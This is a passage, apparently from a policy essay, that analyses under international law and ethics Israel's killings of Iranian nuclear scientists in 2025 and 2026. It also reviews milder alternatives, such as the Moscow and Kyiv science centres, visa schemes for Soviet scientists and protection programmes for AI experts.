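| June 2025 | At least 14 scientists | Air strikes | Israel claimed them |
| March 2026 | An unknown number | Air strikes | Israel claimed them |

Sources differ on how many Iranian nuclear scientists were killed before 2025. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, gives six in *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War*. FDD, a think tank that favours a hard line on Iran, attributes six killings to Israel in *The 9 Iranian Nuclear Scientists Israel Has Eliminated* (2025), five between 2007 and 2012, plus Fakhrizadeh's. Jordan and Whitlark, in *The Long History of Assassinating Nuclear Scientists*, count ten since 2007 but do not name them all, and may include people whom the others would not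 call nuclear scientists.

On 13 June 2025 Israel began twelve days of air strikes on Iran. The Israeli military said it had killed nine nuclear scientists in the opening wave and later published a list of eleven. Joshua Zarka, Israel's ambassador to France, put the total at 14 or more, according to *Israel killed at least 14 scientists in an unprecedented attack* (2025), an Associated Press report published by Arab News.

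The Institute for Science and International Security reaches 19 by adding eight people named in Iranian media. It found no evidence linking any of the eight to Iran's past weapons programme, the Amad Plan, or to SPND, the defence research organisation that succeeded it. The evidence of weapons work is therefore much stronger for the other eleven. Of the eight, one was an antenna specialist and another was married to a man on the Israeli list. A third, the AI researcher Majid Tajan Jari, was reportedly killed when a building opposite his home exploded. The institute may also have counted one man twice, since its list includes both Ali Bakouei Ketrimi and Ali Bekai Karimi.

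Many of the scientists' relatives died too. An attack on 13 June killed the 17-year-old son of the explosives expert Mohammad Reza Seddighi Saber. Seddighi Saber survived, but a later strike killed him.

A second war began on 28 February 2026, two days after American and Iranian negotiators met in Geneva (Davenport, *Trump Strikes Iran Amid Nuclear Talks*, 2026). On 12 March, Israeli prime minister Netanyahu said that Israeli strikes had killed top nuclear scientists (Arab News, *Netanyahu says Israeli strikes have killed top nuclear scientists*, 2026). He said they had died that week and had worked on nuclear weapons (TVB News, *Top Iranian nuclear scientists killed in Israeli-US strikes*, 2026). On 24 March he announced the deaths of two more (Defense Mirror, *Israel Killed Two Iranian Nuclear Scientists in Past Days*, 2026). The reports of his statements do not name the scientists. Iranian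 state media have named some of the dead, including Mahsa Taheri, a 32-year-old missile scientist (Press TV, *32-year-old Iranian scientist who was identified by DNA 10 days after martyrdom*, 2026). On 15 June, Washington and Tehran announced a deal to halt the war (AFP, *The Iranian leaders killed in Israeli-US war*, 2026).

### Whether there was an armed conflict

A judge must first decide whether the killing took place in an armed conflict. Outside one, human rights law permits killing only to stop an imminent threat to life, and a physicist driving to work poses no such threat. After Fakhrizadeh's death, Agnès Callamard, then the UN's expert on extrajudicial executions, said that a targeted killing abroad, outside an armed conflict, violates the right to life.

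Israel and Iran were not openly fighting each other between 2007 and 2012, or in 2020. They exchanged missile and air strikes in 2024, so some lawyers think an armed conflict already existed before June 2025. Others date it from the first Israeli strike that month. Aaron Dumont and Kai Budelmann write in *Beyond the Reactor* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2025) that the law of armed conflict applied from 13 June at the latest, because it covers even the first shot.

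The first-shot rule makes sense for an open attack by one state on another, since civilians need protection from the start. But if the rule also applied to a single covert killing, a state that blew up a scientist's car in peacetime could argue that the bomb itself had started an armed conflict, and that the more permissive law of armed conflict therefore covered the bombing. The best reply is that human rights law and the UN Charter's ban on force still apply to the decision to attack.

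That decision raises a separate question, whether Israel had the right to go to war at all. Nicholas Tsagourias argues in Articles of War's *Assessing the Legality of Israel’s Action Against Iran Under International Law* (2025) that it did, because June 2025 might have been its last chance to prevent a nuclear attack. Many other lawyers disagree. The answer does not change which people soldiers may attack once fighting starts. But the UN Human Rights Committee holds that a state which commits aggression violates the right to life of everyone who dies as a result, so an attack can comply with the law of armed conflict and still violate the civil rights treaty. (Israel has joined that treaty but disputes that it applies abroad.)

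### The three conditions

In an armed conflict, soldiers may attack members of the enemy's armed forces but not civilians. Civilians lose this protection only "for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities", according to a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. Neither Israel nor Iran has joined the protocol, but most states and lawyers regard this rule as customary law, which binds everyone.

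The protocol does not define direct participation. ICRC (2008), guidance that the International Committee of the Red Cross drew up after several years of expert meetings, sets three conditions, all of which an act must meet to count as direct participation. The guidance is not binding, but even its critics mostly accept the conditions and argue about how to apply them.

| Condition | What an attacker has to show | A physicist who calculates a bomb's yield |
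|---|---|---|
| Harm | The act is likely to harm the enemy's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy | Probably met if the state is building a bomb, doubtful if it has not decided to |
| Direct causation | The harm follows directly from the act, or from a military operation of which the act is an integral part | Disputed |
| Link to the conflict | The act is designed to support one side and harm the other | Met for deliberate weapons work, but not for general research that proves useful |

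The harm need not have happened yet. Michael Schmitt, an American military lawyer who took part in the expert meetings, argues in Articles of War's *Attacking Scientists and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2025) that merely possessing a nuclear weapon is enough, because the enemy then has to avoid any operation that might provoke its use. This is persuasive for a state that is about to assemble a bomb, but the facts in June 2025 were less clear. Iran held about 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which needs little further enrichment to reach weapons grade, and Israel said that scientists had secretly carried out the experiments needed for a bomb. But American intelligence agencies assessed that Iran was not actively pursuing one. If they were right, any harm still depended on a political decision that Iran's leaders had not made.

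The link to the conflict depends on the work's purpose, not the worker's feelings about it. In the Red Cross's view, a scientist forced to build a weapon can still lose protection, but one who has no idea what the work is for keeps it.

Iran organised its research in a way that makes this hard to judge. When its leaders scaled down the Amad Plan in 2003, the scientists in charge divided the remaining work into covert and overt parts. Shahriari described the overt part as work they could explain as something else. A doctoral student who measured neutrons in a university laboratory may have helped the weapons effort without knowing it, so an attacker would need evidence about what the student knew as well as about the project.

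### The dispute over causation

Before a weapons scientist's calculations can lead to an explosion, engineers have to build the device and fit it to a missile, a leader has to order its use, and a crew has to launch it. For an act to count as direct participation in hostilities, the ICRC requires the harm to follow in "one causal step", and it names scientific research and weapons design as examples of indirect participation. It makes an exception for work that forms an integral part of a specific military operation.

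A civilian who drives ammunition to soldiers firing at the front takes a direct part in the fighting, but one who drives it from a factory to a port does not, although the truck is a lawful target. Workers in an ammunition factory also keep their protection from direct attack. On this view, a weapons designer resembles the factory worker much more than the driver at the front.

A footnote qualifies this. Experts at the meetings generally regarded civilian scientists as protected, but some doubted whether this could hold for someone whose expertise was so unusual that it might decide the outcome of a war, as with nuclear weapons experts in the Second World War. The footnote is number 122 in the published guidance, though Schmitt cites it as 121.

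The footnote expresses a doubt but does not create an exception. It also concerns the outcome of a conflict already under way. In 1945, American scientists were finishing a bomb for use in the war their country was fighting. Nobody has shown that Iran could have built a weapon in time to affect the twelve days of fighting in June 2025.

Schmitt prefers a test based on how critical a person's work is to the use of force. In the expert meetings, he and others with military experience objected to the Red Cross's treatment of people who assemble roadside bombs. The Red Cross classed assembling a bomb as indirect participation in hostilities and planting it as direct participation, although such bombs were then killing more coalition troops in Iraq and Afghanistan than any other weapon. Schmitt recalls that treating some weapons differently had a fair amount of support among the experts.

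Schmitt leans towards considering the killing of the Iranian scientists lawful but does not reach a firm conclusion. The analysis assumes that they played a significant part in the rapid development of a nuclear weapon, and Schmitt says there are too few public facts to be sure. A government that cites the article as a legal defence would still have to prove this assumption.

Tsagourias goes further and considers the killings lawful if the scientists' expertise was not easily replaceable. The evidence offered is that Iran described two of the dead as major nuclear scientists, and that the Israeli military said senior scientists were running secret experiments. Establishing whether their skills were scarce would require much more information, such as how long it takes to train a replacement.

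Even good evidence of scarcity would not settle the legal question, because according to the ICRC an act can be indispensable without being direct participation in hostilities. An army needs food and money to fight, but the farmers and bankers who provide them are not directly participating. One of several lookouts in an ambush is, even if the others could manage without that person.

Schmitt also proposes that lawyers treat doubtful cases as participation, because this gives civilians a reason to stay away from the fighting. Under the 1977 protocol, however, a person counts as a civilian in case of doubt. The incentive cannot keep scientists away from weapons work if the government forces them to do it, and Schmitt accepts that such scientists can be targets.

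Dumont and Budelmann conclude that the scientists remained civilians and that killing them deliberately was a war crime. They call the expert consensus overwhelming, which is somewhat too strong given the footnote and Schmitt's account of the meetings. But their reading of "direct" is more convincing because soldiers can apply it, while the alternative depends on secret judgments about how advanced a programme is and how much one person matters to it.

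On the public facts, a civilian who did weapons research in June 2025 was therefore probably protected. This would change for a scientist who helped to prepare a particular bomb for a planned attack, because that work would be part of a specific operation. Missile scientists in the 2026 war are a slightly different case because Iran was firing missiles, so the harm is plain. Under the Red Cross's test, however, designing a future missile still causes harm only indirectly.

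### What Hays Parks wrote

Lawyers arguing for and against the killing of scientists both cite *Executive Order 12333 and Assassination* (Parks, 1989), a memorandum that Hays Parks wrote for the US Army when it was revising its manual on the law of war. Both sides can quote it because it treats war and peace differently.

For wartime, Parks notes that experts disagree on how far a civilian must participate in the war effort before becoming a lawful target, and that no treaty settles the question. States have historically treated it as a policy decision. As a rule of thumb, Parks suggests that someone may be a lawful target if the government exempts them from military service because their civilian job is worth more to the war effort. The main example is a scientist in a key position in a vital weapons programme. More than 90 percent of the people in the Manhattan Project were civilians, and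 Parks considered them lawful targets.

In peacetime, by contrast, Parks writes that a country's citizens are "entitled to immunity from intentional acts of violence" by other states. The memorandum allows force in self-defence, including against a continuing threat, but Parks has in mind well-organised terrorist groups that already use violence. The murder of Georgi Markov, a Bulgarian defector whom his country's agents poisoned in London in 1978, is one example of an unlawful peacetime assassination. Secretly planting a bomb under an Iranian physicist's car in 2010 looks much more like that case than an attack on the Manhattan Project.

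Völkerrechtsblog presents what appears to be this memorandum as the position of the United States, but Parks states that the memorandum is not a statement of policy. The Defense Department's law of war manual is a better source for the American position. It lists factors for commanders to consider, including how much an act contributes to military action and whether it significantly threatens the other side. The memorandum also exists in two versions. Department of the Army's *Executive Order 12333 and Assassination* (1989), a later reproduction with notes from 2002, omits a passage that distinguishes the general war effort from militarily useful activities. Parks relied on that distinction a year after the memorandum to argue that wartime rocket and radar scientists were closer to combatants than to civilians.

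The rule of thumb covers far more people than bomb designers. South Korea, for example, lets some science graduates do research instead of serving in the army. In a war, an enemy could argue that the exemption showed how valuable these researchers were.

Parks also cites the Allied raids on the German rocket centre at Peenemünde, where the attackers considered killing scientists as important as destroying missiles. In the main raid, in August 1943, British bombers aimed partly at the scientists' housing. They killed two senior engineers and several hundred forced labourers, whose camp was nearby.

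### Uniforms, homes and families

The argument about causation does not matter if the scientist belongs to the armed forces. Soldiers are lawful targets at any time, whatever their job, unless they are wounded, captured or surrendering. FDD, relying on unnamed Western officials, describes two of the first nine men killed, Mansur Asgari and Abdulhamid Manouchehr, as members of Iran's armed forces. One news site called Seddighi Saber a senior officer in the Revolutionary Guards. If Israel can prove these claims, it has a much better case for killing those three than for killing the others.

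Neither a defence ministry salary nor past military service makes someone a soldier. Fereydoon Abbasi-Davani joined the Revolutionary Guards after the 1979 revolution and took part in operations in the war with Iraq, but this does not show what his status was in 2025. Dumont and Budelmann think that Fakhrizadeh did his research as a member of the armed forces or a similar body. His military status is the best documented of any of the scientists, but it would help to justify the killing only if Israel and Iran were in an armed conflict in 2020, which is doubtful.

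Time and place also matter when the target is a civilian. In the Red Cross's view, civilians lose protection only while they carry out specific hostile acts, not because of their jobs. Even if calculating a bomb's yield counted as such an act, a physicist would regain protection on going home. The United States rejects this "revolving door" for people who repeatedly take part in hostilities. Israel hit several of the scientists at home, and Abbasi-Davani died in the building where another target, Mohammad Mehdi Tehranchi, lived.

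If the scientist was a protected civilian, the attack was unlawful whatever its military advantage. If the scientist was a lawful target, the attacker still had to take feasible precautions, and the expected harm to other civilians, including Seddighi Saber's son and the neighbours, could not be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct" military advantage. A possible delay in a weapon that does not yet exist is a real benefit, but it is hard to call it concrete and direct.

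The covert attacks usually harmed fewer bystanders, including the scientists' families, than the air strikes did. Fakhrizadeh's wife was reportedly unhurt, although she was in the same car when he was shot. An air strike on an apartment block cannot be so selective. Yet the covert attacks are easier to condemn as peacetime murder, and Israel has a better legal argument for the air strikes.

A weapons laboratory can be a lawful target even if the people inside are civilians, but the attacker must count their likely deaths as civilian harm. The Red Cross takes the same view in its example of an ammunition truck driven by a civilian.

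During the June war, Israel also used social media to threaten a much larger group of scientists with death if they worked on nuclear weapons, and offered rewards to informants, according to the Institute for Science and International Security. The institute adds that scientists will now also fear for their families. The law of armed conflict prohibits threats of violence whose main purpose is to spread terror among civilians. A threat against a scientist's children would violate this rule, though a warning to leave a weapons project may not.

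### The moral arguments

Steven David, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, told the Associated Press that the scientists were legitimate targets because they worked for a regime that had called for Israel's elimination and helped it develop the weapons to carry this out. This is an argument from *liability*, the idea that people can act in ways that forfeit their right not to be attacked. The philosopher Jeff McMahan argues in *Killing in War* (2009) that liability depends on moral responsibility for an unjust threat, and that being a soldier does not by itself make someone liable.

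The argument exposes something odd in the law. A conscript who cooks for an army is a lawful target around the clock, while a civilian who chooses to design a nuclear weapon is probably protected. Many people would consider the designer more responsible. Abbasi-Davani said on Iranian television that he would work on nuclear weapons if asked, which makes it hard to describe him as an innocent academic. (The words "if asked" also suggest that nobody had asked him yet.)

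But in McMahan's account, a scientist who is responsible for a threat is liable to be killed only if the killing is necessary to avert the threat and proportionate to it. If a colleague can take over within six months, the death averts very little. An Iranian official claimed that hundreds of nuclear scientists could replace those killed. If this is true, it undermines both the moral and the strategic case for the killings.

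A further objection is that the intelligence may be wrong, and the risk of a mistake grows with the number of targets. Suppose the intelligence on each of 14 people is 90 percent reliable and the errors are independent. The chance that it is right about all of them is 0.9^14, or about 23 percent, and one or two of the dead would probably have been the wrong people. Attackers accept such odds for soldiers in wartime, but they can at least recognise soldiers by their uniforms. Scientists have no such mark, and the American agent who might have shot Heisenberg in 1944 had only a lecture to judge him by. The evidence against scientists is also usually secret.

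Michael Walzer takes a middle position in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), arguing that munitions workers may be attacked in the factory but not at home. Applied to scientists, this rule would permit a strike on a weapons laboratory during a war but not on an apartment block at night. Following it would be less effective, since scientists can stay away from a laboratory once a war starts, but it would spare their families.

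Some analysts worry most about the precedent these killings set. Pavel Podvig, who studies nuclear arsenals, asked where a state would stop, and whether it would start killing physics students. Zarka replied in effect that Israel distinguishes people who know physics from those who turn uranium into warheads. That distinction is sensible, but only the attacker can tell whether it has been followed.

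David also argued that German and Japanese leaders would not have hesitated to kill the scientists of the Manhattan Project. This is probably true, but it shows what the rule would permit if everyone used it, not that those leaders would have been right. Israel is widely believed to have nuclear weapons, so Iran could describe the scientists who maintain them in David's terms. On 15 June 2025, two days after the first killings, an Iranian missile hit the Weizmann Institute, one of Israel's leading research centres, and destroyed several laboratories.

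Schmitt's test is not limited to nuclear physics. An engineer who keeps a targeting system running during a war may contribute more directly to the fighting than someone who designs a future bomb. If states accept that critical expertise makes a civilian a target, the same argument will apply to AI researchers whose models armies use in combat. The liability argument is most convincing for a few senior people who knowingly lead an active weapons programme during a war. Israel may have had such people on its list, but it has not published the evidence others would need to judge.

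### Earlier cases

Jordan and Whitlark have collected the widest set of cases, nearly 100, but it includes captures and threats as well as killings. The United States and Israel have allegedly carried out the most attacks, and Britain and the Soviet Union have also been involved. Since 1950, attackers have most often targeted scientists working for Egypt, Iraq and Iran. Jordan and Whitlark conclude that such attacks may delay a nuclear programme but are unlikely to destroy it, and could make the government want nuclear weapons more.

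That is a cautious reading of difficult data. Covert attacks enter the record only if someone discovers them, and a quiet threat that succeeds may never become known. States also tend to attack the programmes that worry them most, which are often the most advanced, so a simple comparison with those not attacked would be misleading. The Allies' capture of German physicists in 1945 is also poor evidence of what killing a physicist achieves.

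Some of the best evidence that attacks on weapons scientists have an effect comes from Egypt in the early 1960s. Its rocket programme relied on West German engineers, and Israeli agents sent letter bombs and threatened the engineers' families to make them leave. Most had left by the later 1960s, though partly because they were offered better jobs at home. Intimidation may work less well in Iran, where most of the scientists are natives and can't escape the threat by going home.

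In 1980 somebody killed Yahya al-Mashad, an Egyptian physicist who worked for Iraq, in a Paris hotel, and in 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's reactor. Iraq then started a larger and more secret nuclear programme. Gerald Bull, a Canadian engineer who was building an enormous gun for Iraq, was shot dead in Brussels in March 1990. Nobody claimed responsibility, though many suspected Israel. The gun project may have collapsed because it depended on Bull, but British customs officers also seized parts of the barrel only a few weeks after his death.

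### How much expertise Iran lost

Zarka claimed that the killings of June 2025 had set Iran back "by quite a number of years". The Institute for Science and International Security makes the best argument for this. It accepts that Iran coped with the earlier, isolated deaths, but thinks that June 2025 was different because Israel killed many people at once, frightened their possible successors and destroyed documents and equipment. In a secret programme, perhaps only a few people knew how all the parts were meant to fit together.

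Its profiles of the eleven men on the Israeli list support some of this. Six had expertise in explosives or in setting them off at many points at once. Four knew about neutron initiators, which start the chain reaction, and at least three about computer simulation. A programme that loses one explosives expert can promote the deputy, but if it loses six, it may lose the deputies too. However, the profiles cover only the dead, so they don't show whether the programme lost six of eight experts, which would be crippling, or six of sixty, which would not.

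The eleven were on average 60 years old, and at least nine had worked on the Amad Plan, which ended in 2003 or 2004. Their experience was rare, because few Iranians have ever taken part in an organised effort to build a bomb. They had also had two decades to train others, and Tehranchi alone supervised dozens of theses.

They had also prepared for losses. At the 2003 meetings, Tehranchi wanted the group to document everything it had done, and Alimohammadi wanted it to collect all scientific records and keep its good staff. Israel stole much of the resulting archive in 2018 and destroyed a copy in June 2025, but Iran may have other copies. Written records would save a successor a lot of time, but the successor would still have to acquire the tacit knowledge behind them.

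Mark Fitzpatrick, a former American diplomat who worked on non-proliferation, expects less qualified substitutes to "get the job done eventually". Podvig considers uranium the main obstacle, because the rest is reasonably well known. Lova Rinel, an analyst in Paris, points to Fakhrizadeh, whose death delayed the programme without stopping it, and calls such killings more symbolic than strategic. The president of Shahid Beheshti University, which lost five nuclear scientists, said that Iran could fill the gap but would need time, a position between these views and the ambassador's.

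Killings can also speed a programme up. Within a week of Fakhrizadeh's death in November 2020, Iran's parliament passed a law that required enrichment to 20 percent and threatened to restrict inspections. Iran began enriching to that level in January 2021. The killing was not the only cause, because parliament was already working on the bill, but it made the bill much harder to oppose. In July 2025 Iran suspended cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which left outsiders knowing less about the programme.

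Events in 2026 cast some doubt on the claim of a long delay. If Israel had killed the essential people in June 2025, it is surprising that it still found "top" nuclear scientists to kill nine months later. *Israel Continues to Kill Key Iranian Officials* (Vilches Arguello, 2026) reports that on 19 March Netanyahu declared Iran no longer able to enrich uranium. Five days later he announced the deaths of two more nuclear scientists. They may have been lower-ranking scientists whose importance he exaggerated, but Iran had still not run out of nuclear scientists.

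The second war also makes the effect of the killings harder to isolate. Press TV's *US-Israeli attacks damage 44 Iranian scientific centers* (2026) gives an Iranian official's estimate of about $1.9 billion in damage to research and higher education. A student who would have replaced a dead professor may now have no laboratory. Iranian state media also celebrate the dead as martyrs, as in Press TV's *National Elites Day* (2026). Jordan and Whitlark expected this to be one way that killings strengthen support for a programme. The coverage shows what the government wants people to think, but it is weak evidence of whether young physicists are keen to join.

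As of late 2026, there appears to be no reliable public estimate of how many weapons specialists Iran has left. Israel has reason to understate the number, and Iran has reason to overstate it.

### What would show a delay

A delay is the time between when a state would have got a weapon without the killings and when it gets it. Nobody can observe the first date, so an official should at least ask which part of the work was slowing the programme down.

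If a state produces weapons-grade uranium and designs the weapon at the same time, it has a bomb when the slower task is finished. If the uranium takes *M* years, the weapon work takes *W* years and the killings add *d* years to that work, the delay is max(*M*, *W* + *d*) − max(*M*, *W*). In the table, which uses invented figures, the weapon work takes one year and the killings add two.

| Years to produce the uranium | Bomb ready without the killings | Bomb ready with them | Delay |
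|---|---|---|---|
| Half a year | 1 year | 3 years | 2 years |
| 2 years | 2 years | 3 years | 1 year |
| 4 years | 4 years | 4 years | None |

Killing scientists achieves most if enough enriched uranium for a weapon survives bombing, and least if bombing has already stopped uranium production for years, unless the state needs the same people to rebuild its plants. Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites and killed its scientists at the same time in 2025, so any claim that the killings alone delayed the program by several years depends on what happened to Iran's 400 kilograms of enriched uranium.

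A researcher with access to Iran's records could compare teams within the programme. Suppose the explosives team lost its leaders and the missile guidance team did not. Both teams met eight of every ten deadlines before the killings, but afterwards the explosives team met three and the guidance team six. The guidance team's decline reflects bombing, sanctions and general disorder, so only the explosives team's further drop of three deadlines in ten points to the loss of its leaders. The killings may also frighten people into leaving both teams, in which case the comparison would understate their effect.

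The killings of 2010 to 2012 would be a cleaner test than those of 2025 because nobody was bombing Iran's laboratories then, although sanctions were tightening and the Stuxnet computer virus was damaging centrifuges. Between 2010 and 2013, Iran roughly doubled its installed centrifuges, but this proves little about the killings because most of the victims did not work on enrichment. The useful records would show when the groups that lost Shahriari or Rezaeinejad had planned to finish particular experiments and when they finished them.

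## Looking for a less harsh way to reach the same end

A government that restricts a scientist has to show that no milder measure would have worked about as well. Officials tend to just assert this, and a judge cannot check the claim without knowing what happened when governments tried milder measures. There is such a record for weapons scientists, because from the 1990s the United States, Europe, Japan and others paid tens of thousands of people in the former Soviet Union to do civilian research in their home countries.

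### The science centres in Moscow and Kyiv

State funding for Russian science fell by 75 percent between 1991 and 1994, according to the Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, a summary of a lecture by Deborah Ball of the Livermore laboratory. In 1996 the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, noted that a mid-level researcher earned about $100 a month. Western governments feared that Iran, Iraq or North Korea would hire these researchers, and some were looking for foreign employers. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* recounts that Igor Domaradskij, a former director of the bioweapons institute at Obolensk, offered his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow in March 1992 and reportedly got no reply.

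In November 1992 the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to set up the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in Moscow. A separate agreement with Ukraine a year later created the Science and Technology Center in Ukraine (STCU), in Kyiv, with almost identical rules. The ISTC figures below are mostly from its *Fact Sheet*. The STCU figures are from Euromaidan Press' *Trump cuts US from nuclear non-proliferation center*, except the number of scientists, which is from the Kyiv Post's *Program aims to reduce terrorist threat by funding former weapons scientists*.

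| | ISTC | STCU |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | November 1992 | October 1993 |
| Start | March 1994 | First grants in December 1995 |
| Total funding | Over $1.6 billion | Over $470 million |
| Projects | Over 4,500 | Nearly 2,400 |
| Scientists | Over 80,000 | 11,000 in about the first five years |

Institutes proposed civilian projects, and a board of member governments chose which ones to fund. The centres paid project participants directly and tax-free, which made it harder for an institute's director to keep the money. The centres also sent staff to check on the work. The scientists usually kept their jobs, so the grant topped up their salary.

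The ISTC's totals come to about $20,000 per scientist, often spread over several years. In 2010 it awarded $25.5 million to more than 11,000 people, or about $2,300 each, according to NTI's *International Science and Technology Center (ISTC)*. These sums could make a difference only because the scientists were so poor.

The centres were slow to start. The National Academies recorded that the Kyiv centre approved its first 12 projects, worth $1.6 million, four years after the Soviet Union collapsed. A scientist determined to sell weapons knowledge could have left long before then.

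### Russia leaves

In August 2010, President Dmitry Medvedev signed a decree to take Russia out of the ISTC. The Astana Times' *ISTC to be Headquartered at Nazarbayev University in 2015* reports that Russia gave no official reason, but that the centre's then director thought Russian officials considered its mission in Russia finished. The centre closed its Moscow office in 2015 and moved to Kazakhstan.

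Russians made up over 60,000 of the first 75,000 scientists ISTC helped, so their departure changed the centre completely. In 2016 only 1,129 scientists received ISTC grants, about a tenth of the number in 2010. The centre now mostly runs projects and training on chemical, biological and nuclear safety around the world. ISTC's *Annual Report 2022* lists 47 active projects worth $53.7 million, two-thirds of it from the European Union. The centre's governing board met in Armenia in October 2026.

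Russia has since accused both centres of helping to develop biological weapons. The ISTC denies this and points out that, as a member, Russia approved the projects it now complains about. Other governments might learn from this that accepting foreign money for their weapons scientists can later become a political embarrassment.

The Kyiv centre has lost its American funding. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international organisations, including the STCU (Federal Register, 2026). The centre's board had approved $16.2 million for 2025, and the European Union remains a donor. The decision came while war was displacing Ukrainian scientists, some of whom have skills that the centre was created to keep from hostile states. It would also make it harder for the United States to argue, in a court that applied the necessity test, that only a harsh measure was left,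 because the government had stopped paying for the milder one.

### What Russian scientists said they would do

For about ten years nobody knew whether the grants kept anyone at home. Ball and the sociologist Theodore Gerber tried to find out by surveying more than 600 physicists, chemists and biologists at twenty Russian institutes. When they introduced the survey in PONARS Eurasia's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, they wrote that they had seen no evidence that the programmes worked. In *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, Ball and Gerber (2005) report that a fifth of the scientists surveyed would consider working in a "rogue" state; they had asked about Iran, Iraq, Syria and North Korea.

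Ball gave the exact share as 21 percent. Among scientists who had received a Western grant it was 12 percent, and among the others 25 percent. (Half the sample had received a grant, so these two figures should average 18 or 19 percent, and the lecture summary does not account for the difference.)

The grants may not explain the whole gap. Western funders may have favoured scientists who spoke English and had friends abroad, and who probably had little wish to move to Pyongyang anyway. The best comparison would be with the 12 percent of the sample who applied for a Western grant and did not get one, but the lecture summary counts them together with people who never applied. Scientists with Western grants were also less willing to go than those with only Russian ones. Contact with Western colleagues may therefore have mattered as well as money, or Western grants may have been larger.

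In the survey, weapons experience made no difference to a scientist's willingness to go. But Russia's nuclear ministry kept the survey's researchers out of its institutes, so they missed the people who worried Western governments most. The State Department's science centre programme paid for the survey, so it had an interest in the result. Scientists who said they would consider moving may also never do so.

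If the grants caused the entire gap of 13 percentage points, however, it took about eight grants to stop one scientist from considering such a move. At $20,000 each, that is roughly $150,000 per person dissuaded. If only one in twenty of these people would really have gone, preventing one departure cost about $3 million. That is a good price for keeping an experienced bomb designer out of Iran, but a poor one for a chemist with no weapons experience.

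### Grants to people who were no threat

*Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, examined a related programme that the Department of Energy had run since 1994, partly through the two science centres. The department said it had supported over 16,770 scientists. GAO had complete payment records for about 6,450 people on 97 projects. More than half of these people had never claimed any experience with weapons of mass destruction, and about 972 were born in 1970 or later, too late to have worked on Soviet weapons.

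Ten institutes told GAO that the money helped them recruit and keep younger scientists who might otherwise have moved to the West. The programme may therefore have strengthened some of the institutes it was meant to steer towards civilian work. The department claimed to have helped create 2,790 lasting jobs, but did not check them. At one Russian institute it reported 350 jobs, while the institute counted 160, most part-time.

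An earlier GAO audit, from 1999, found that 63 percent of the programme's money had been spent in the United States, according to Internet Scout's *Nuclear Nonproliferation*. Some of the scientists it paid were still helping weapons programmes, in Russia and elsewhere. Any grant that tops up a salary has this weakness, because the recipient can take the money and continue the same work.

These audits are evidence of waste, but that waste should be compared with the harm restrictions do. Visa screening and exit bans also affect many people who pose no threat, who lose a doctorate or years of contact with their families. When a grant goes to the wrong person, taxpayers lose a few thousand dollars and a laboratory gets some civilian research. Anyone comparing the two should therefore tolerate much poorer targeting in grants than in restrictions.

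Ending support for institutes that can fund themselves would also be a fairly simple remedy for the waste. The State Department, which funded the science centres, identified such institutes and stopped funding them. The Department of Energy had no plan to do the same and was still funding 35 projects at 17 institutes that the State Department considered self-sufficient.

### Visas that went unused

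The United States also allowed some of these scientists to immigrate. The *Soviet Scientists Immigration Act of 1992* made up to 750 permanent residence visas available to experts in nuclear, chemical, biological and other advanced weapons fields, plus their families. Applicants did not need a job offer.

About 300 of the 750 visas were still unused when the Act expired in 1996, according to the Federal Register's *Classification of Certain Scientists of the Commonwealth of Independent States* (2005). One reason was that applicants had to prove what they had worked on. The Federal Register's *Classification of Certain Scientists of the Commonwealth of Independent States* (1995) records warnings that some of the best-qualified people could not, because revealing secret defence work could get them punished. Meanwhile, people with no weapons expertise were sending convincing letters, so officials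 were unwilling to ask for less evidence. As the deadline approached, INS's *Sunset of Soviet Scientist Classification* (1996) instructed officials to deny every petition still pending when the Act expired.

Congress revived the scheme in September 2002 for four years and raised the limit to 950. Under a new procedure, applicants needed only a letter from the State Department, which already knew many of them through the science centres. This was a real improvement, but it took effect in May 2005, 16 months before the scheme was due to end.

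In 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Biden administration asked Congress to let Russians with advanced scientific degrees apply for residence without an employer's sponsorship, but Congress left the proposal out of its aid package.

Residence is a strong alternative for scientists because it adds to their choices. It is less attractive to the home state, which loses the expert to a country that may be a rival. The US government openly counted the use of these scientists' skills in America among the benefits of the 1992 Act. Russia agreed to the science centres because they kept its scientists in Russia, and a state that signs an AI agreement would probably also prefer an arrangement that keeps its experts at home.

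### Protection instead of confinement

China reportedly discouraged AI leaders from visiting the United States partly because it feared they might be detained there. If a government fears that others will harm or pressure its experts, it can offer them protection and let them decide whether to accept it.

In July 2025, after Israel's attacks on Iranian scientists, Frazier proposed protecting American AI experts. His model is witness protection, which costs a little over $80,000 a year per person and can include guards and a new place to live. Protecting 300 people at that price would cost about $24 million a year, although Frazier expects the cost to be higher for experts who stay in public view. He also suggests subsidies for companies that protect their own staff, and a channel for those companies to tell federal agencies about threats and planned trips abroad.

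Frazier insists that the programme be voluntary, since a compulsory one would conflict with constitutional limits on restricting movement. The channel for reporting trips is the part most likely to become compulsory. If companies made reporting a condition of employment and officials advised against particular journeys, it could become a travel permit in practice. The European Court of Human Rights was not persuaded by Russia's argument that its defence workers had consented to travel restrictions in their contracts. Frazier recognises the danger and recalls Nikolai Vavilov, a leading Soviet geneticist whose own government arrested him in 1940.

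Experts who want to expose a dangerous project need protection from their own state. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Israel's nuclear centre at Dimona, described its weapons work to a British newspaper in 1986. Israeli agents lured him from London to Rome and abducted him, and he spent 18 years in prison. After his release, Israel barred him from leaving the country.

Asylum law may not protect scientists who become whistleblowers. The 1951 Refugee Convention covers people who fear persecution on certain grounds, including political opinion, but their home state can present the case as an ordinary prosecution for revealing secrets. Most countries also consider claims only from people who have already reached their territory, which an exit ban prevents. A government that wanted whistleblowers to come forward would have to promise them and their families residence in advance. American law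 already allows officials to admit up to 100 people a year for national security reasons, outside the normal immigration rules.

Even when an offer is clear, scientists may not accept it. In 2002 the UN Security Council authorised weapons inspectors in Iraq to take scientists and their families abroad for interviews. The inspectors had taken no one by the invasion in March 2003, and scientists whose extended family would remain in Iraq had good reason to refuse.

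### When inducements fail

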